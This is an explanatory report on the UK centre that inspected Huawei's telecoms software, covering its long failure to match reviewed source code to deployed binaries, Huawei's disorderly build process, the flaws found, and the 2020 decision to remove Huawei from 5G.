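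The engineers tried the same method on CentOS, a free operating system that Huawei used widely. Of the 94,888 files produced, 85.87% matched before any changes, and 94.56% matched after the engineers applied the rules they had written for Huawei's products. They explained another 5,021 files and fixed 91 more with additional rules for the Python programming language. That left 52 files unexplained, like the two files in the invented example. CentOS is useful evidence because other researchers can obtain its source and repeat the experiment.

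These percentages come from comparing two builds that the researchers ran themselves, so they show that the build is repeatable, but not that customers received the result. For the comparison with released products, Shi and colleagues cite the centre in Banbury, which confirmed a match for eight product builds. They call the centre an independent auditing agency, although Huawei owned it. The method also has a gap where Huawei could not get another company's source code, because its engineers recorded only the package's name and version. In those cases, a match shows that both builds included the same ready-made package, but the inspector has no source from which to rebuild it.

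By the time of the paper, 239 Huawei products were using the method, but the centre had confirmed only eight builds. There was little outside confirmation because of Huawei's confidentiality. *Lila* (2026), which presents a system for monitoring repeatable builds, describes their purpose as letting third parties check published software for themselves. Five or six separate installations were rebuilding Debian's packages in 2026, and Levsen asked for more so that users would not have to trust him alone. When code is closed, only people to whom the manufacturer gives access can repeat the build.

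### Who builds and who checks when the code is closed

Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company, says visitors to its review centres can compile its software from the source code and compare the result with the public version. It began offering outsiders access to its code in October 2017, when it was facing questions about how Russian spies had allegedly learned of tools that its software would have treated as malware (Fortune, 2017). It now has centres in 13 cities, open to government regulators and business customers. Visitors have read-only access to the code and rebuild the software on Kaspersky's premises with help from its experts, according to Security MEA's *Kaspersky expands its network of Transparency Centers*.

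This goes further than reading code, but Kaspersky decides who may do it. The company can refuse a request on security grounds. According to its Kaspersky Transparency Center page, it also excludes any intelligence or law enforcement agency with a mandate or capability for offensive cyber operations. That rule would seem to exclude the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ. The published arrangements don't include inspecting customers' computers, so a customer would have to compare the files to find out whether an installed copy matched the public version.

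The British government joined Microsoft's older Government Security Program on 31 January 2003 (Microsoft, 2003). Participants could read the source code of Windows but not alter or recompile it, according to Route Fifty's *Microsoft to let national governments review source code* (2003). British officials could therefore look for flaws, but they could not rebuild Windows to check that the code they read had produced the copies on their own computers.

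Microsoft has since relaxed that restriction. Visitors to its secure sites can compile components and examine them with additional tools, according to Microsoft's *Transparency Centers*. Microsoft's *Government Security Program* reports that more than 100 agencies, from over 40 countries and international organisations, take part in the wider programme. In that overview, Microsoft offers read-only access online and deeper inspection at four centres, but no comparison with released binaries and no check of installed copies. An agency that compiled a component could attempt the comparison itself if it had the same tools and settings as Microsoft and the build was repeatable.

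The United States uses a different method for voting systems, in which an outside laboratory builds the binary. The Election Assistance Commission (EAC), the federal agency that certifies these systems under a voluntary programme, calls this a trusted build. The EAC's *What is a trusted build and why is it used?* describes the procedure. An accredited laboratory reviews the manufacturer's source code, then completely erases a computer and prepares it for the build. The manufacturer may watch, but the laboratory controls the machine. The laboratory checks hashes to confirm that the source code has not changed since the review, compiles it, and installs the result on the voting equipment. It records a hash of every installed file and tests that installation against the federal guidelines.

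Because the laboratory's own build becomes the certified version, nobody has to reconcile it with a separate binary from the manufacturer. The build doesn't have to be repeatable, as long as the laboratory can keep a reliable record of what it did. This is practical for software that a laboratory can compile on its own equipment, but much less so for a large AI model, because an auditor could rarely afford to run the training. The laboratory also doesn't build operating systems or antivirus programs, which arrive as finished binaries. It checks their hashes against those of the original suppliers without reading their source.

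According to the county papers *Election Code Voting Systems* (2023), the laboratory gives the EAC the source code, its hashes, a description of the build environment and the finished program before certification. The EAC's notice to laboratories, *NOC 16-02* (2016), required them to catalogue these files at the end of each round of testing, confirm that the storage media were readable and test the compilation. If a dispute arises, investigators have the materials to repeat the build.

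The laboratory's independence is limited because it works under contract to the manufacturer. The EAC's *Voting System Test Laboratory Program Manual Version 3.1* (2026) does not treat a contract for certification testing as a conflict of interest. It does bar laboratory staff who test a system from owning a stake in its maker, and it bars a laboratory from testing a system it helped to develop. Huawei's ownership of the centre in Banbury would have broken these rules.

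Election officials can complete the check by comparing the hashes of the files on their voting equipment with those of the certified version. Of the three arrangements, only this one includes a way to check copies in use, but it protects a particular machine only if somebody makes the comparison on that machine. Officials may also depend on the manufacturer for the tools to do this. The EAC's *Testing & Certification Program Manual, Version 2.0*, since replaced, required the manufacturer to create the tools for identifying a certified system. An official who used such a tool needed some assurance that it reported what was actually on the machine.

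## Why could the centre not match the source code to the software in UK networks?

Huawei could not say exactly what had gone into its software. Until 2017 it also sent the centre only part of the source code, so the centre could not rebuild the binaries and compare them with the released ones. Once Huawei had sent the rest, its engineers found that their build process was not repeatable. By 2018 the centre had matched one product's source code to its binary. This was a version that no UK operator could install. The centre verified eight builds in 2019, but only through special projects.

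The table sets the state of the match beside the Oversight Board's verdict at the time.

| Date | The match between source and binary | The Board's verdict on the risks |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | The centre's first attempt fails | The Board does not yet exist |
| March 2015 | The Board's summary does not mention the match | Sufficiently mitigated |
| May 2016 | The Board says early work "shows promise" | Sufficiently mitigated |
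| December 2016 | Huawei promises full code and build environments | No new verdict |
| July 2017 | The Board reports incomplete code and a build that does not repeat | Sufficiently mitigated |
| About September 2017 | Huawei finishes sending the code again | No new verdict |
| July 2018 | One of four pilot products matches | Limited assurance |
| March 2019 | No operator can install the matching version, and three pilots are unfinished | Limited assurance |
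| September 2020 | The Board reports eight verified builds for 2019 | Limited assurance |
| June 2021 | The Board reports eight builds for 2020, possibly different ones | Progress on the match, but no overall improvement in software quality |

### Part of the source code

The first attempt failed because of how Huawei's headquarters prepared the code. Huawei kept its source code in repositories, which record every version of every file. The HCSEC Oversight Board explained in 2020 that a delivery team at headquarters selected the code for the features UK operators had bought and sent the centre only that code.

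Building software requires more code than inspecting one of its features. The selection may still have seemed reasonable to the people who made it, since an inspector needs a feature's code to understand how it works. But one feature may call code written for another, and the build scripts need every file on their list. If a file is missing, the build may stop. It may finish if an engineer supplies a substitute, but the binary will then differ from the one Huawei released.

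The missing files could also have affected the review. If Huawei's released programs contained features that UK operators had not bought, the centre could not review those features because it did not have their code. The Board did not say whether the programs contained such features.

In 2011 the centre also did not yet have any of Huawei's platform code, so it could not have completed a build of any product that relied on the platform, whatever the delivery team had selected.

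The Board's 2020 account skips from the failed attempt in 2011 to December 2016, when Huawei promised to provide the full code and the build environments and to deliver binary equivalence for all its products. It does not say when the centre learned why its attempt had failed, or whether anyone pressed Huawei for the missing files during those years.

Some people in government seem to have believed that no source code was missing. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's 2015 summary, the National Security Adviser's review of December 2013 described the centre as the best way to ensure "continued complete access" to Huawei's products, code and engineers. The review also found that Huawei's cooperation appeared exemplary once systems were established. By the Board's later account, the centre did not get the full code until more than three years after the review.

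The amount of code may have made it harder to notice that some was missing, because an inspector with too much to read has little reason to suspect that anything is absent. In 2016 the HCSEC Oversight Board described tools that the centre had written to pick out the files that contributed to a final build from a "massive oversubscription of code". The centre was therefore receiving a lot of code it did not need, while Huawei was still withholding some of the code it needed. The practical test for missing code is to rebuild the software, because a build that matches the release cannot have lacked anything it needed.

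Huawei and the HCSEC Oversight Board agreed that the company would send all the code again by December 2017, and Huawei finished three months early. The centre found that every new package contained more code than before, according to the Board's 2018 report. The Board did not say how much more, or what the additional code did. The centre had therefore based its earlier evaluations on incomplete packages.

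In 2020 the Board wrote only that full code for UK products "appears" to have been provided since 2017. The caution was sensible, because at the time of the redelivery nobody could yet rebuild the products to confirm that the new packages were complete.

### Three favourable verdicts

When the Board gave its favourable verdicts in 2015, 2016 and 2017, the centre had not shown that its source code matched any binary in a UK network. The Board became more open about this each year, but its overall verdict did not change.

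The summary of the 2015 report covers the quality of the centre's technical work, its staffing and its independence from Huawei. It does not mention matching source code to binaries, which the centre had tried and failed to do four years earlier.

In its 2016 report, the HCSEC Oversight Board called binary equivalence one of the key capabilities for long-term assurance. It said that the complexity of Huawei's build made this "very challenging" but that the centre's work showed promise. It described that work as initial, although the centre had first tackled the problem in 2011. The Board also warned that a small step in Huawei's version numbers did not always mean a small change in the code, and that successive versions of a product were not always related in obvious ways. An inspector who had approved one version therefore could not assume that the next was nearly the same.

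By 2017 the Board knew about both main faults. According to the 2018 report, the 2017 report had described how only partial source code was extracted and how Huawei's engineers had failed to produce the same binary each time they built a product. The Board added that these faults limited any assurance it could provide. Yet the 2017 report to the National Security Adviser repeated the favourable verdict.

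By the Board's own account, the strategy had always included matching the source code to the software in UK networks, so part of it was missing throughout the three years of favourable verdicts. In the Board's defence, the centre was only one protection among several, and in 2016 the Board had judged the centre's work appropriate "for the current stage" of the arrangements, which implied that more was to come. Even so, at least in 2017, the headline verdict was more reassuring than the technical findings justified.

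### Four pilot products

After the 2017 report, Huawei's development engineers were to do more of the manual work of producing a match, and the centre was to verify the result. Huawei had agreed to fund three additional posts, but the centre left them unfilled in 2017 because it could not tell which skills the new arrangement would need.

Huawei's engineers first investigated why the centre's builds were not repeatable, and concluded that the company's own process was at fault. The NCSC and the centre then asked them to analyse four products from different parts of the company. One was a broadband head end, the equipment at the operator's end of customers' broadband lines. The others came from the product lines for 4G radio equipment, the 4G core network (which handles users' data behind the radio masts) and optical transmission. All four had the same kind of problem.

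In 2018, the HCSEC Oversight Board reported that one product, the broadband head end, could be repeatedly built from source to produce the version Huawei distributed, after considerable effort by everyone involved. The Board expected to have repeatable builds of the other three products, and to see work on a second batch finished, in the first half of 2018. It expected all the remaining products to follow by the middle of 2020. The report is dated July 2018, after the first two deadlines had passed.

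In that report the Board reduced its assurance to "limited", partly because the centre could not match the source code it had examined to the operators' software. The Board said the reduction would last until the work was complete. A second reason was that some third-party software in Huawei's equipment, including components critical to security, would lose long-term support in 2020, often before the equipment was due for retirement. The Board's chairman had already written to the National Security Adviser about the build problem in February.

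The Board lowered its assurance even though Huawei had just sent the missing code, because the pilots had shown that the problem affected product lines across the company. The centre could no longer treat it as a difficulty with one product. The lower rating reflected what the Board had learned, and does not show that the networks had become more dangerous between 2017 and 2018.

The HCSEC Oversight Board reported that by March 2019 no UK operator had been able to install the matching version of the head end, the one success. That version depended on particular versions of something else, which the Board did not name and the UK networks did not have. For example, a new release of network equipment may work only with a certain version of the software that manages it.

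Huawei had delivered binaries for the other three pilot products and marked them as ready for general release, but the centre had not finished checking them. It was only beginning work on the 4G core product at the end of 2018, and it had postponed work on the optical product to 2019. More than eight years after it opened, the centre had not matched Huawei's source code to any software that a UK operator was running.

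### Why Huawei's builds did not repeat

Huawei's engineers kept producing unexpected files during the pilots, so the centre analysed the whole build process. The Board described this as working backwards from an "exceptionally complex and poorly controlled development and build process" to the causes. Ordinary sources of variation, such as dates and folder names, change the result of a build even when the inspector knows every input. Many of the faults at Huawei were worse because they left the inspector unsure what the inputs were.

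The first fault was that Huawei ran its builds on virtual machines that were not clean. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's 2019 report, many of these machines already contained other source code, some irrelevant to the product, and leftovers from earlier builds. Suppose one leftover is a file compiled the previous month. The build tools may treat it as current and put it into the new product instead of compiling the source that the inspector has read. The centre, starting from a clean machine, would compile the current source and get a different binary, with no way to explain the difference until someone found the old file.

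Huawei's tools also caused problems. Its engineers had installed some of them several times on the same machine, and others on machines where they weren't needed. If two copies of a compiler are different versions, the result can depend on which copy the computer finds first. A record that names only the compiler would not show which version was used.

Many of the tools were also long out of support, and some were unpredictable by design. A non-deterministic compiler can produce different machine code each time it compiles the same source, for instance because it processes parts of the program in no fixed order. Other tools optimised a program (rearranged it to run faster) differently depending on environment variables. These are named settings that a computer passes to the programs it runs, and they may have nothing to do with the product. Two engineers could therefore get different binaries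 from the same source and compiler because their computers had different settings. The centre, in Banbury, could not easily recreate many of Huawei's build environments.

The source code records were no better. Huawei's teams managed product code, platform code and components from other suppliers in three different ways, although a finished product contained all three. Anyone who wanted to know exactly what was in a build had to piece together records that followed different rules.

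The centre found many copies and versions of the same components in the products. Some components that appeared to have identical version numbers contained significant differences. This is especially bad for an inspector, who usually requests files by version number and could therefore ask for the right version and still receive the wrong code. Some components also went back to an older version when the product moved to a newer one, so the inspector could not assume that a newer product contained newer components.

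The centre also found circular dependencies. In the simplest case, two components each need a finished copy of the other before they can be compiled, so the engineer has to start from an existing copy of one of them. The inspector then needs to know where that copy came from and which source produced it, which means repeating the same check on an earlier build.

The NCSC saw some of this for itself in June 2018, when the Board met at Huawei's offices in Shanghai. Huawei first presented its intended process for managing software components, with evidence that its teams followed it. The NCSC then chose one component, a widely used encryption library called OpenSSL, and engineers searched Huawei's live development database for it. They found that Huawei let its products use an unmanageable number of versions, including some that were no longer supported. Huawei had said in a 2013 white paper,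 which the Board later quoted, that its central repository allowed it to manage such components throughout their lives. The live search is better evidence than the white paper or the presentation because the engineers checked Huawei's own records.

The faults were a problem for Huawei as much as for the centre. The NCSC had little confidence that the company understood what any particular build contained or could trace a problem to its true cause. Operators also doubted whether copies of Huawei's software with similar version numbers were alike. Huawei tested some builds in an operator's configuration before release, which made them more reliable in that configuration but could hide problems that would appear if the operator changed its settings.

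### A warning that Huawei rejected

CESG, the NCSC's predecessor, first demanded proper configuration management from Huawei in 2010, the year the centre opened. Huawei invested in it and made some improvements, but did not apply them consistently across its teams or to everything that goes into a build.

In 2016, at the NCSC's request, the centre wrote a report describing many of the faults. Huawei rejected the findings. The HCSEC Oversight Board disclosed this in 2019 without giving Huawei's reasons, and added that later work had shown the same faults throughout the company's product lines. The Board did not give the month of the centre's report, so it is unclear whether its members knew of the findings when they wrote in May 2016 that the work on binary equivalence showed promise.

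In 2016 Huawei rejected the centre's description of the build process, yet that December it promised a result that depended on fixing that process. By 2018 it had accepted the criticism. If it had done so in 2016, its engineers could have started repairing the builds about two years sooner.

The centre's staff were independent enough to report faults in their owner's engineering that the owner denied, and they turned out to be right. But the centre could not make Huawei act on the report, and the public did not hear of it for three years.

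### Whether to carry on

In March 2019 the Board questioned the value of continuing with binary equivalence. It had always seen the programme as an interim step to get some assurance despite Huawei's complicated build process. Each match took a great deal of manual work and applied to only one version of one product. Unless Huawei improved the process, its engineers and the centre would have to repeat much of the work for the next version. The Board observed that in a well-run company, normal engineering produces the link between source and binary as a side effect.

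The NCSC and the centre therefore agreed that it would be better to rebuild the process from scratch. The NCSC still aimed for a repeatable build of every Huawei product in the UK, but it concluded that the existing process made this impractical "at any useful scale". It advised the Board that assurance would stay limited until the process had fundamentally changed.

The problem with this plan was how long it would take. Huawei had announced it would spend $2 billion over five years to transform its software engineering. The Board called the sum a proposed initial budget for activities Huawei had not yet specified, and the NCSC's technical director thought five years was roughly the best case. If the centre had stopped trying to match individual builds, operators already using the equipment might have had to wait until 2023 or later for any proof that the centre had read the code running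 in their networks.

Huawei supplied different versions of a product to different customers, which made both approaches harder. In 2019 the four UK operators with Huawei's 5G base stations were running five versions of the software between them. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board, Huawei said all five came from a single product line, but its patches changed so much that the centre had to analyse a different body of code for each operator. The centre would also have to match each version to its source code separately. The NCSC wanted one version for all UK operators, and for customers abroad too, so that a single evaluation would cover more networks.

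### Eight builds, and perhaps eight more

Work on individual builds continued and went better than the HCSEC Oversight Board had expected. During 2019 the centre verified binary equivalence for eight product builds, which the Board said gave confidence that the centre had inspected the specific products deployed in UK networks. A later table in the Board's report says the centre had verified that it "can check" equivalence across eight builds. This could mean only that the centre was able to check them, but the main text is explicit that it verified equivalence, and Huawei's engineers reported the same number of confirmed matches.

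The Board did not name the products or say whether any of the eight builds were different versions of the same product. The centre completed 42 product evaluations in 2019. Evaluations and builds are different units, so the two figures can't be turned into a percentage, but they suggest that the centre was still reviewing far more software than it had matched.

Huawei had simplified and significantly improved its build process for some products used in the UK. The NCSC welcomed this but had no evidence that the company had changed its approach elsewhere. The NCSC called binary equivalence "a bespoke project" and did not expect it to be sustainable. A match produced through a special project can be just as good as one from a routine build, but it covers only the build it was produced for. The Board had warned in 2019 that a single good build would give no confidence about the long term, and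 its assurance was still limited after eight good builds.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's 2021 report says that during 2020 Huawei provided products that met the NCSC's expectation for eight product builds, meaning that the source code could easily be linked to the products in UK networks and any differences easily explained. It does not say whether these were the same eight builds as in 2019. The phrase "during 2020" suggests new builds, but the report does not call them additional or give a cumulative total, so the number matched by the end of 2020 could be anywhere from eight to sixteen. The report also says only that Huawei provided the products and, unlike the previous report, does not say that the centre verified them.

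Huawei also made a broader commitment to deliver binary equivalence for the officially released versions of all carrier products (those for network operators) that it sold into the UK from December 2020. This was about six months later than the target date the Board set in 2018 for completing the work. Equipment already installed could still run older, unmatched software until an operator upgraded it, and the Board did not say whether every patch counted as an officially released version.

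The 2021 report repeats this promise but can't show whether Huawei kept it, because the report covers only the period to the end of December 2020, when the new arrangement had been running for a month at most. Huawei was using its method for verifiable builds on 239 products, which suggests progress beyond a handful of special cases, but that figure isn't limited to the UK.

It is also hard to tell whether Huawei had repaired the underlying build process. The 2021 report lists configuration management and the use of a single version among the subjects the Board had raised with Huawei in previous years, but not among those for 2020. The NCSC expected the Telecommunications (Security) Bill to provide a different way to deal with such long-term problems. The Board therefore reported progress on the match without answering its earlier question about whether the progress would last.

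### An unproven match and a deliberate swap

According to the Board's reports, nobody could show before the verified builds that the code the centre had read was the code in the networks. The reports do not establish that Huawei gave the centre one program and its customers another, because an old file left on a build machine could make two binaries differ, as could a hidden function added on purpose.

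In both the 2019 and 2020 reports, the NCSC attributed the defects in general to poor engineering and poor security practice, and said it did not believe they were the result of interference by the Chinese state. The evidence supports that judgement. The centre found the same kinds of disorder across Huawei's product lines, and the disorder made it harder for Huawei to understand and repair its own products. Huawei is unlikely to have accepted such widespread problems just to hide something from one laboratory.

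But the NCSC's statement covered only the defects it had found. Without a match, the centre had no direct way to establish that a binary was free of deliberate changes. A disorderly build process would also have made a deliberate change harder to spot among the many unexplained differences. For the products that the centre could not match, the lack of evidence of a swap is therefore only weak evidence that none took place.

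The Board described what the delivery team left out of the incomplete deliveries but did not say why. The team selected code by the features that customers had bought, which suggests a commercial or administrative rule. Huawei's headquarters had also been reluctant from the start to let its code leave China. But a wish to keep certain files from the centre would have produced the same gap. The 2018 report says that the new packages were larger and mentions nothing malicious in them, but it does not say whether the centre had finished examining the additional code.

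The evidence is much stronger, but only for the eight builds verified in 2019. If somebody had added a function to one of those binaries without changing the source, the comparison should have shown a difference that dates, folder names or leftover files could not explain. This assumes that the compiler was sound and that the build environment had no hidden changes of its own.

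## What did the review achieve while the match was unproven?

The centre reported several hundred flaws and other problems in Huawei's products to UK operators in 2018, and significantly more in 2019. Huawei generally fixed the flaws found in 2019, and in 2020 it fixed all those the centre reported, but its overall engineering improved little. In July 2020 the government decided to remove Huawei from 5G networks. The immediate cause was a change in American sanctions.

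The lack of proof that the binaries matched the source code weakened the centre's favourable findings more than its unfavourable ones. An engineer who finds a flaw in the source code can try to exploit it on real equipment. If the attack works, the product has the flaw, whatever source it was built from. But finding no flaws in the source is evidence about the product only if Huawei built the binary from that source. The centre could therefore collect sound evidence of poor quality for years before it could vouch for any product.

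### Products, networks and hundreds of flaws

The centre did two main kinds of review. In a product evaluation, it examined one Huawei product on its own. In a solution evaluation, it examined all or part of an operator's network, with several Huawei products working together. A solution evaluation could show, for example, whether an attacker could reach a flaw that looked dangerous in the laboratory.

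The centre completed 27 product evaluations in 2017, 39 in 2018, 42 in 2019 and 24 in 2020. It also completed three solution evaluations in 2018, four in 2019 and five in 2020. The four in 2019 covered early 5G radio equipment, a fixed broadband network and a 4G core network. The HCSEC Oversight Board attributed the 2020 fall in product evaluations to the pandemic, and thought the centre had still covered a reasonable cross-section of the equipment in use.

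These figures count finished reviews and are a poor guide to their depth. The centre's analysts relied on software tools to scan all the code, because the products were too large to analyse effectively without them. The centre also wrote special reports at the request of the NCSC or the Board. The HCSEC Oversight Board counted eight of these in 2019, but its breakdown adds up to eleven: two on software quality, four on a particular security problem and five on binary equivalence. Perhaps some reports covered more than one subject.

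The timing of the reviews was also open to criticism. In June 2019 an MP asked about the risk of evaluating 5G equipment after operators had installed it. The government replied that the centre's plan was driven by the operators' commercial rollout (Parallel Parliament, *Question to the Cabinet Office*). It declined to say which equipment the centre had evaluated, calling this commercially sensitive. The public therefore could not tell how much 5G equipment was running before the centre had examined it.

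Many of the flaws were serious, and many were basic. In its 2019 report, the HCSEC Oversight Board listed weak encryption, errors that let an outsider crash the equipment, and default login details, which the manufacturer sets in advance and an attacker may be able to look up. Some flaws the centre had already reported remained in newer versions. According to the NCSC, an attacker who knew of the flaws and had enough access might be able to stop part of a network, reach users' traffic or reconfigure equipment. Most operators had designed their networks to make that access hard to get.

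The number of flaws found each year is a poor measure of changes in Huawei's quality. The NCSC attributed the increase in 2019 to the centre's growing skill and a few badly written components. It did not think Huawei's products had become worse, but it saw no marked improvement either. To find out whether the software was improving, the centre had to examine two versions of the same product in the same way.

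### Two versions of a base station

The Oversight Board commissioned such a comparison at the Shanghai meeting in June 2018. At that meeting, engineers searched Huawei's live database for OpenSSL, the encryption library the NCSC had chosen. The versions listed as permitted for use in products included some with publicly known flaws. The NCSC concluded that Huawei's process left its products "unsupportable in general".

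The database recorded what Huawei's products were allowed to contain, while the comparison showed what was actually in one of them, the LTE eNodeB, a base station for 4G mobile networks. Huawei had intended the later of the two versions compared to include its engineering improvements. The HCSEC Oversight Board published the centre's count of OpenSSL code in each version.

| OpenSSL code in the base station | Earlier version | Later version |
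|---|---|---|
| Full copies | 70, from 4 OpenSSL versions | 6, from 2 OpenSSL versions |
| Partial copies | 304, from 14 OpenSSL versions | 17, from 3 OpenSSL versions |
| Fragments | From 10 OpenSSL versions | From the same 10 versions |

The reduction was an improvement because when somebody discovers a flaw in OpenSSL, a manufacturer has to correct every affected copy, and six copies are much easier to find than 70. But the fragments were still scattered through the later version, along with OpenSSL files that Huawei's programmers had modified. That version appeared to contain code vulnerable to ten publicly disclosed flaws, some dating from 2006, more than a decade before the centre reported them in the product.

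### A safe name for an unsafe function

The centre also checked whether the base station followed Huawei's own rules for handling memory. In the programming language C, the function `memcpy` copies a given number of bytes from one place in memory to another without checking that they fit. Suppose a program sets aside 256 bytes for a message and an attacker sends 300. `memcpy` copies all 300, and the last 44 overwrite whatever is next in memory, which may let the attacker take control of the equipment. A safe version also takes the size of the destination and won't copy more than will fit.

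The centre counted calls to safe and unsafe functions in the binary on one of the base station's processing boards. This board handled untrusted messages from outside the network, so its code should have been written with particular care.

| Kind of function | Calls to safe versions | Calls to unsafe versions | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying memory, like `memcpy` | Over 5,000 | Over 600 | About 11% |
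| Copying text, like `strcpy` | Over 1,400 | Over 400 | About 22% |
| Composing text, like `sprintf` | Over 2,000 | Almost 200 | About 9% |

Every unsafe call depends on the programmer having remembered to check the size first, so it is a flaw only if that check is missing.

When the centre turned to the source code, it found a more troubling practice. C lets programmers define macros, which are rules for replacing one piece of text with another before the compiler starts work. The HCSEC Oversight Board printed an example of the kind of macro in Huawei's code:

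`#define SAFE_LIBRARY_memcpy(dest, destMax, src, count) memcpy(dest, src, count)`

The left side has the name of a safe function and includes `destMax`, the size of the destination. The right side drops that size and calls the unsafe `memcpy`. In the example with the 300-byte message, a programmer could use the safe name and correctly state that the destination holds 256 bytes, but the macro would discard that number and the program would copy all 300 bytes.

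Another macro did call a safe function, but passed it the length of the message as the size of the destination. The function would therefore check the message's length against itself and would write, for example, 300 bytes into a 256-byte space.

The names that make source code readable were misleading here. An inspector who saw `SAFE_LIBRARY_memcpy` in the middle of a program would reasonably move on, and would find the problem only by looking up the macro's definition, perhaps in a different file. The first macro's problem was visible in the binary, because only the call to `memcpy` remained there. The second macro was probably harder to catch in the binary, since it produced a call to a safe function with the wrong number. If the centre counted such calls as safe, the table understates the danger.

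A proven match would not have helped with either macro. Even if Huawei had built the binary faithfully from the source that the centre read, the product would still have copied too many bytes. The NCSC thought that some developers might be "actively working to hide bad coding practice", though the developers may only have wanted to satisfy an automatic checking tool without rewriting old code. The effect on someone reading the code was the same either way. The centre also found that programmers had inappropriately silenced warnings from such tools.

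The Board asked Huawei for a plan to repair this one product by 19 October 2018, then extended the deadline by a week. The document Huawei submitted was mostly a security analysis of base stations, drawn mainly from American government guidance, and a description of how Huawei's processes were supposed to work. The NCSC allowed four more weeks and saw no substantive progress. When the centre examined the base station's software again in 2019, Huawei had corrected the specific problems in the earlier reports, but the code was still poor and still broke Huawei's own rules.

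### Critical faults in broadband equipment

In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in Huawei's fixed access products, which connect customers' lines to the network. The flaws were in the code that processes messages from the users' side, so an attacker might not have needed to get inside the operator's network first. The HCSEC Oversight Board said operators had to take "extraordinary action" to reduce the risk. To the best of the NCSC's knowledge, nobody exploited the flaws in the UK.

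Huawei issued a patch within the agreed time, but the patch introduced another major problem, a command that switched off the product's additional layers of protection. The NCSC considered this evidence of "a complete lack of security awareness". The NCSC had also told Huawei to rewrite the code completely and redesign the product's security. By the 2020 report, Huawei had updated a significant amount of the code but had not finished the rewrite, and it had promised the redesign by June 2020. A year later, the HCSEC Oversight Board reported that Huawei had repaired all the flaws and rewritten some of the code, and that the centre had examined the new code. The Board's report did not mention the redesign.

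An old operating system from another company had made these flaws more dangerous. Huawei used it in a very large number of circuit boards across UK networks. All the programs running on it shared the same memory, so a flaw in one could give an attacker control of the rest. The NCSC identified the problem, which Huawei had missed, and repairs in the networks began 18 months later.

By the end of 2019, Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17% of the affected boards. They dealt with another 35% during 2020, though engineers often had to visit equipment in person during the pandemic. A further 23% reached the end of their supported life, and the remaining 25% still needed work. The 23% do not count as repairs, because the end of support does not make a board safer, and the Board did not say whether operators had removed them. Huawei and the operators therefore made just over half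 of the boards safer within about two years, in response to a problem that British inspectors had raised.

### Was the model working?

In both 2019 and 2020, the NCSC told the HCSEC Oversight Board that the centre's discoveries of faults were "an indication of the model working properly", and that the British strategy was still the best way to manage the risk of using Huawei. The discoveries are convincing evidence that the centre could detect faults. But they can't settle whether the model worked, because the NCSC could also have claimed success if the centre had found very little, which would have suggested that the products were safe. It matters more whether the equipment became safer.

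By that standard the results were mixed. Some of Huawei's products improved on some measures. The NCSC observed that Huawei fixed specific problems when directed to, but did not see this extend to its engineering in general. One of the products with the critical flaws of 2019 had already been through Huawei's improvement programme. The HCSEC Oversight Board found no overall improvement in 2020 towards the quality the NCSC expected.

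The Board's reports also don't show whether the centre met its original goal of reducing the risk of Huawei equipment to roughly that of equipment from established manufacturers, because the Board's remit covered only Huawei. A similar laboratory might have found hundreds of flaws in Ericsson's products too, or far fewer.

Some commentators doubted the centre's independence and ability. Commsrisk, a trade website, called its assessments "supposedly independent" because Huawei paid for them. The centre's record of criticising Huawei, its owner, is good evidence that it was independent. Derek Jones, who writes about software engineering, mocked the NCSC's description of the centre's researchers as "world-class". He had heard that good software engineers preferred better-paid work in industry. That is hearsay, though it fits the centre's difficulty in recruiting. The flaws the centre found are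 better evidence of its ability than the NCSC's praise or what Jones had heard.

Other critics accepted the findings and drew a harsher conclusion. A comment article in the NZ Herald argued that security incompetence might be reason enough to block Huawei, even without evidence of spying. This is a serious argument, because a hostile government can exploit flaws it did not plant. The NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects, but it said that a range of attackers could exploit them.

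American officials and the House of Commons Defence Committee were more concerned with Huawei's loyalties. Fortune (2020) reported that US officials had said Huawei kept access to its products that could enable spying, and that American intelligence had raised concerns that Chinese state security funded the company. In October 2020 the Defence Committee said there was "clear evidence of collusion" between Huawei and the Chinese Communist Party apparatus. The centre could neither confirm nor refute most of this. Its engineers might have found a hidden means of access in the code, but they could not have learned from the code who funded Huawei or what its executives would do if Beijing asked for help.

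In February 2020 an MP asked whether the centre provided an adequate model for reducing the risks to national security. The minister expressed "complete confidence" in the technical assessment of the UK's security experts, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Huawei* (2020). The government used the same words in its answer to the Defence Committee, UK Parliament's *Government Response to the Committee's Second Report of Session 2019–21*, and added that it had published more of its security assessments of 5G and telecoms networks than any other country. The published assessments were unusually frank, but the experts were judging a strategy that they had helped to design and run.

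Huawei had long denied direct links with the Chinese state, but it accepted the criticism of its engineering and promised the $2 billion programme. By the 2020 report, the NCSC had still seen neither a credible plan nor a reasonable allocation of the money.

### Why Huawei had to leave 5G

On 28 January 2020 the government announced that Huawei could stay in the less sensitive parts of 5G networks. It advised operators to use higher-risk suppliers like Huawei only under restrictions, including a plan for each supplier that the NCSC would design and oversee. Huawei's plan included the centre's continued work. By then the Board had given only limited assurance for two years running, but the centre's findings had not persuaded ministers to exclude the company.

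In May 2020 the United States changed its foreign-produced direct product rule, which extends American export controls to some goods made abroad with American technology. Chip factories outside the United States depended on American tools and software, so Huawei could no longer count on getting the chips it had designed for its own equipment. It would have to use other chips, which is why the NCSC doubted that it could provide assurance for some products. On 14 July the UK government announced that operators must stop buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and remove what they already had by the end of 2027.

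The new development between January and July was the change in American rules, which is the best explanation for the reversal. The centre's findings help to explain why the change mattered. In 2019 the HCSEC Oversight Board wrote that even limited assurance was possible only because British experts understood the defects in the existing equipment fairly well. Huawei's teams worked inconsistently, so the experts had little reason to assume that the next product would have the same defects. New chips would have made much of the centre's knowledge less useful, and the NCSC had no confidence in Huawei's engineering to make up for that loss.

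Ministers were also under pressure from Washington and from MPs who wanted Huawei out, and the technical documents cannot show how much this influenced them. Fortune reported that the government justified the ban by citing security problems that could result from US sanctions, rather than bad intent by Huawei.

The Oversight Board said that it had no input into the decisions of 2020. This was formally true, but its chair, Ciaran Martin, also ran the NCSC, whose analysis supported the decisions. The transcript in the House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee's *The Security of 5G* (2020) shows that he gave evidence alongside the defence and digital secretaries on 30 June, two weeks before the July announcement.

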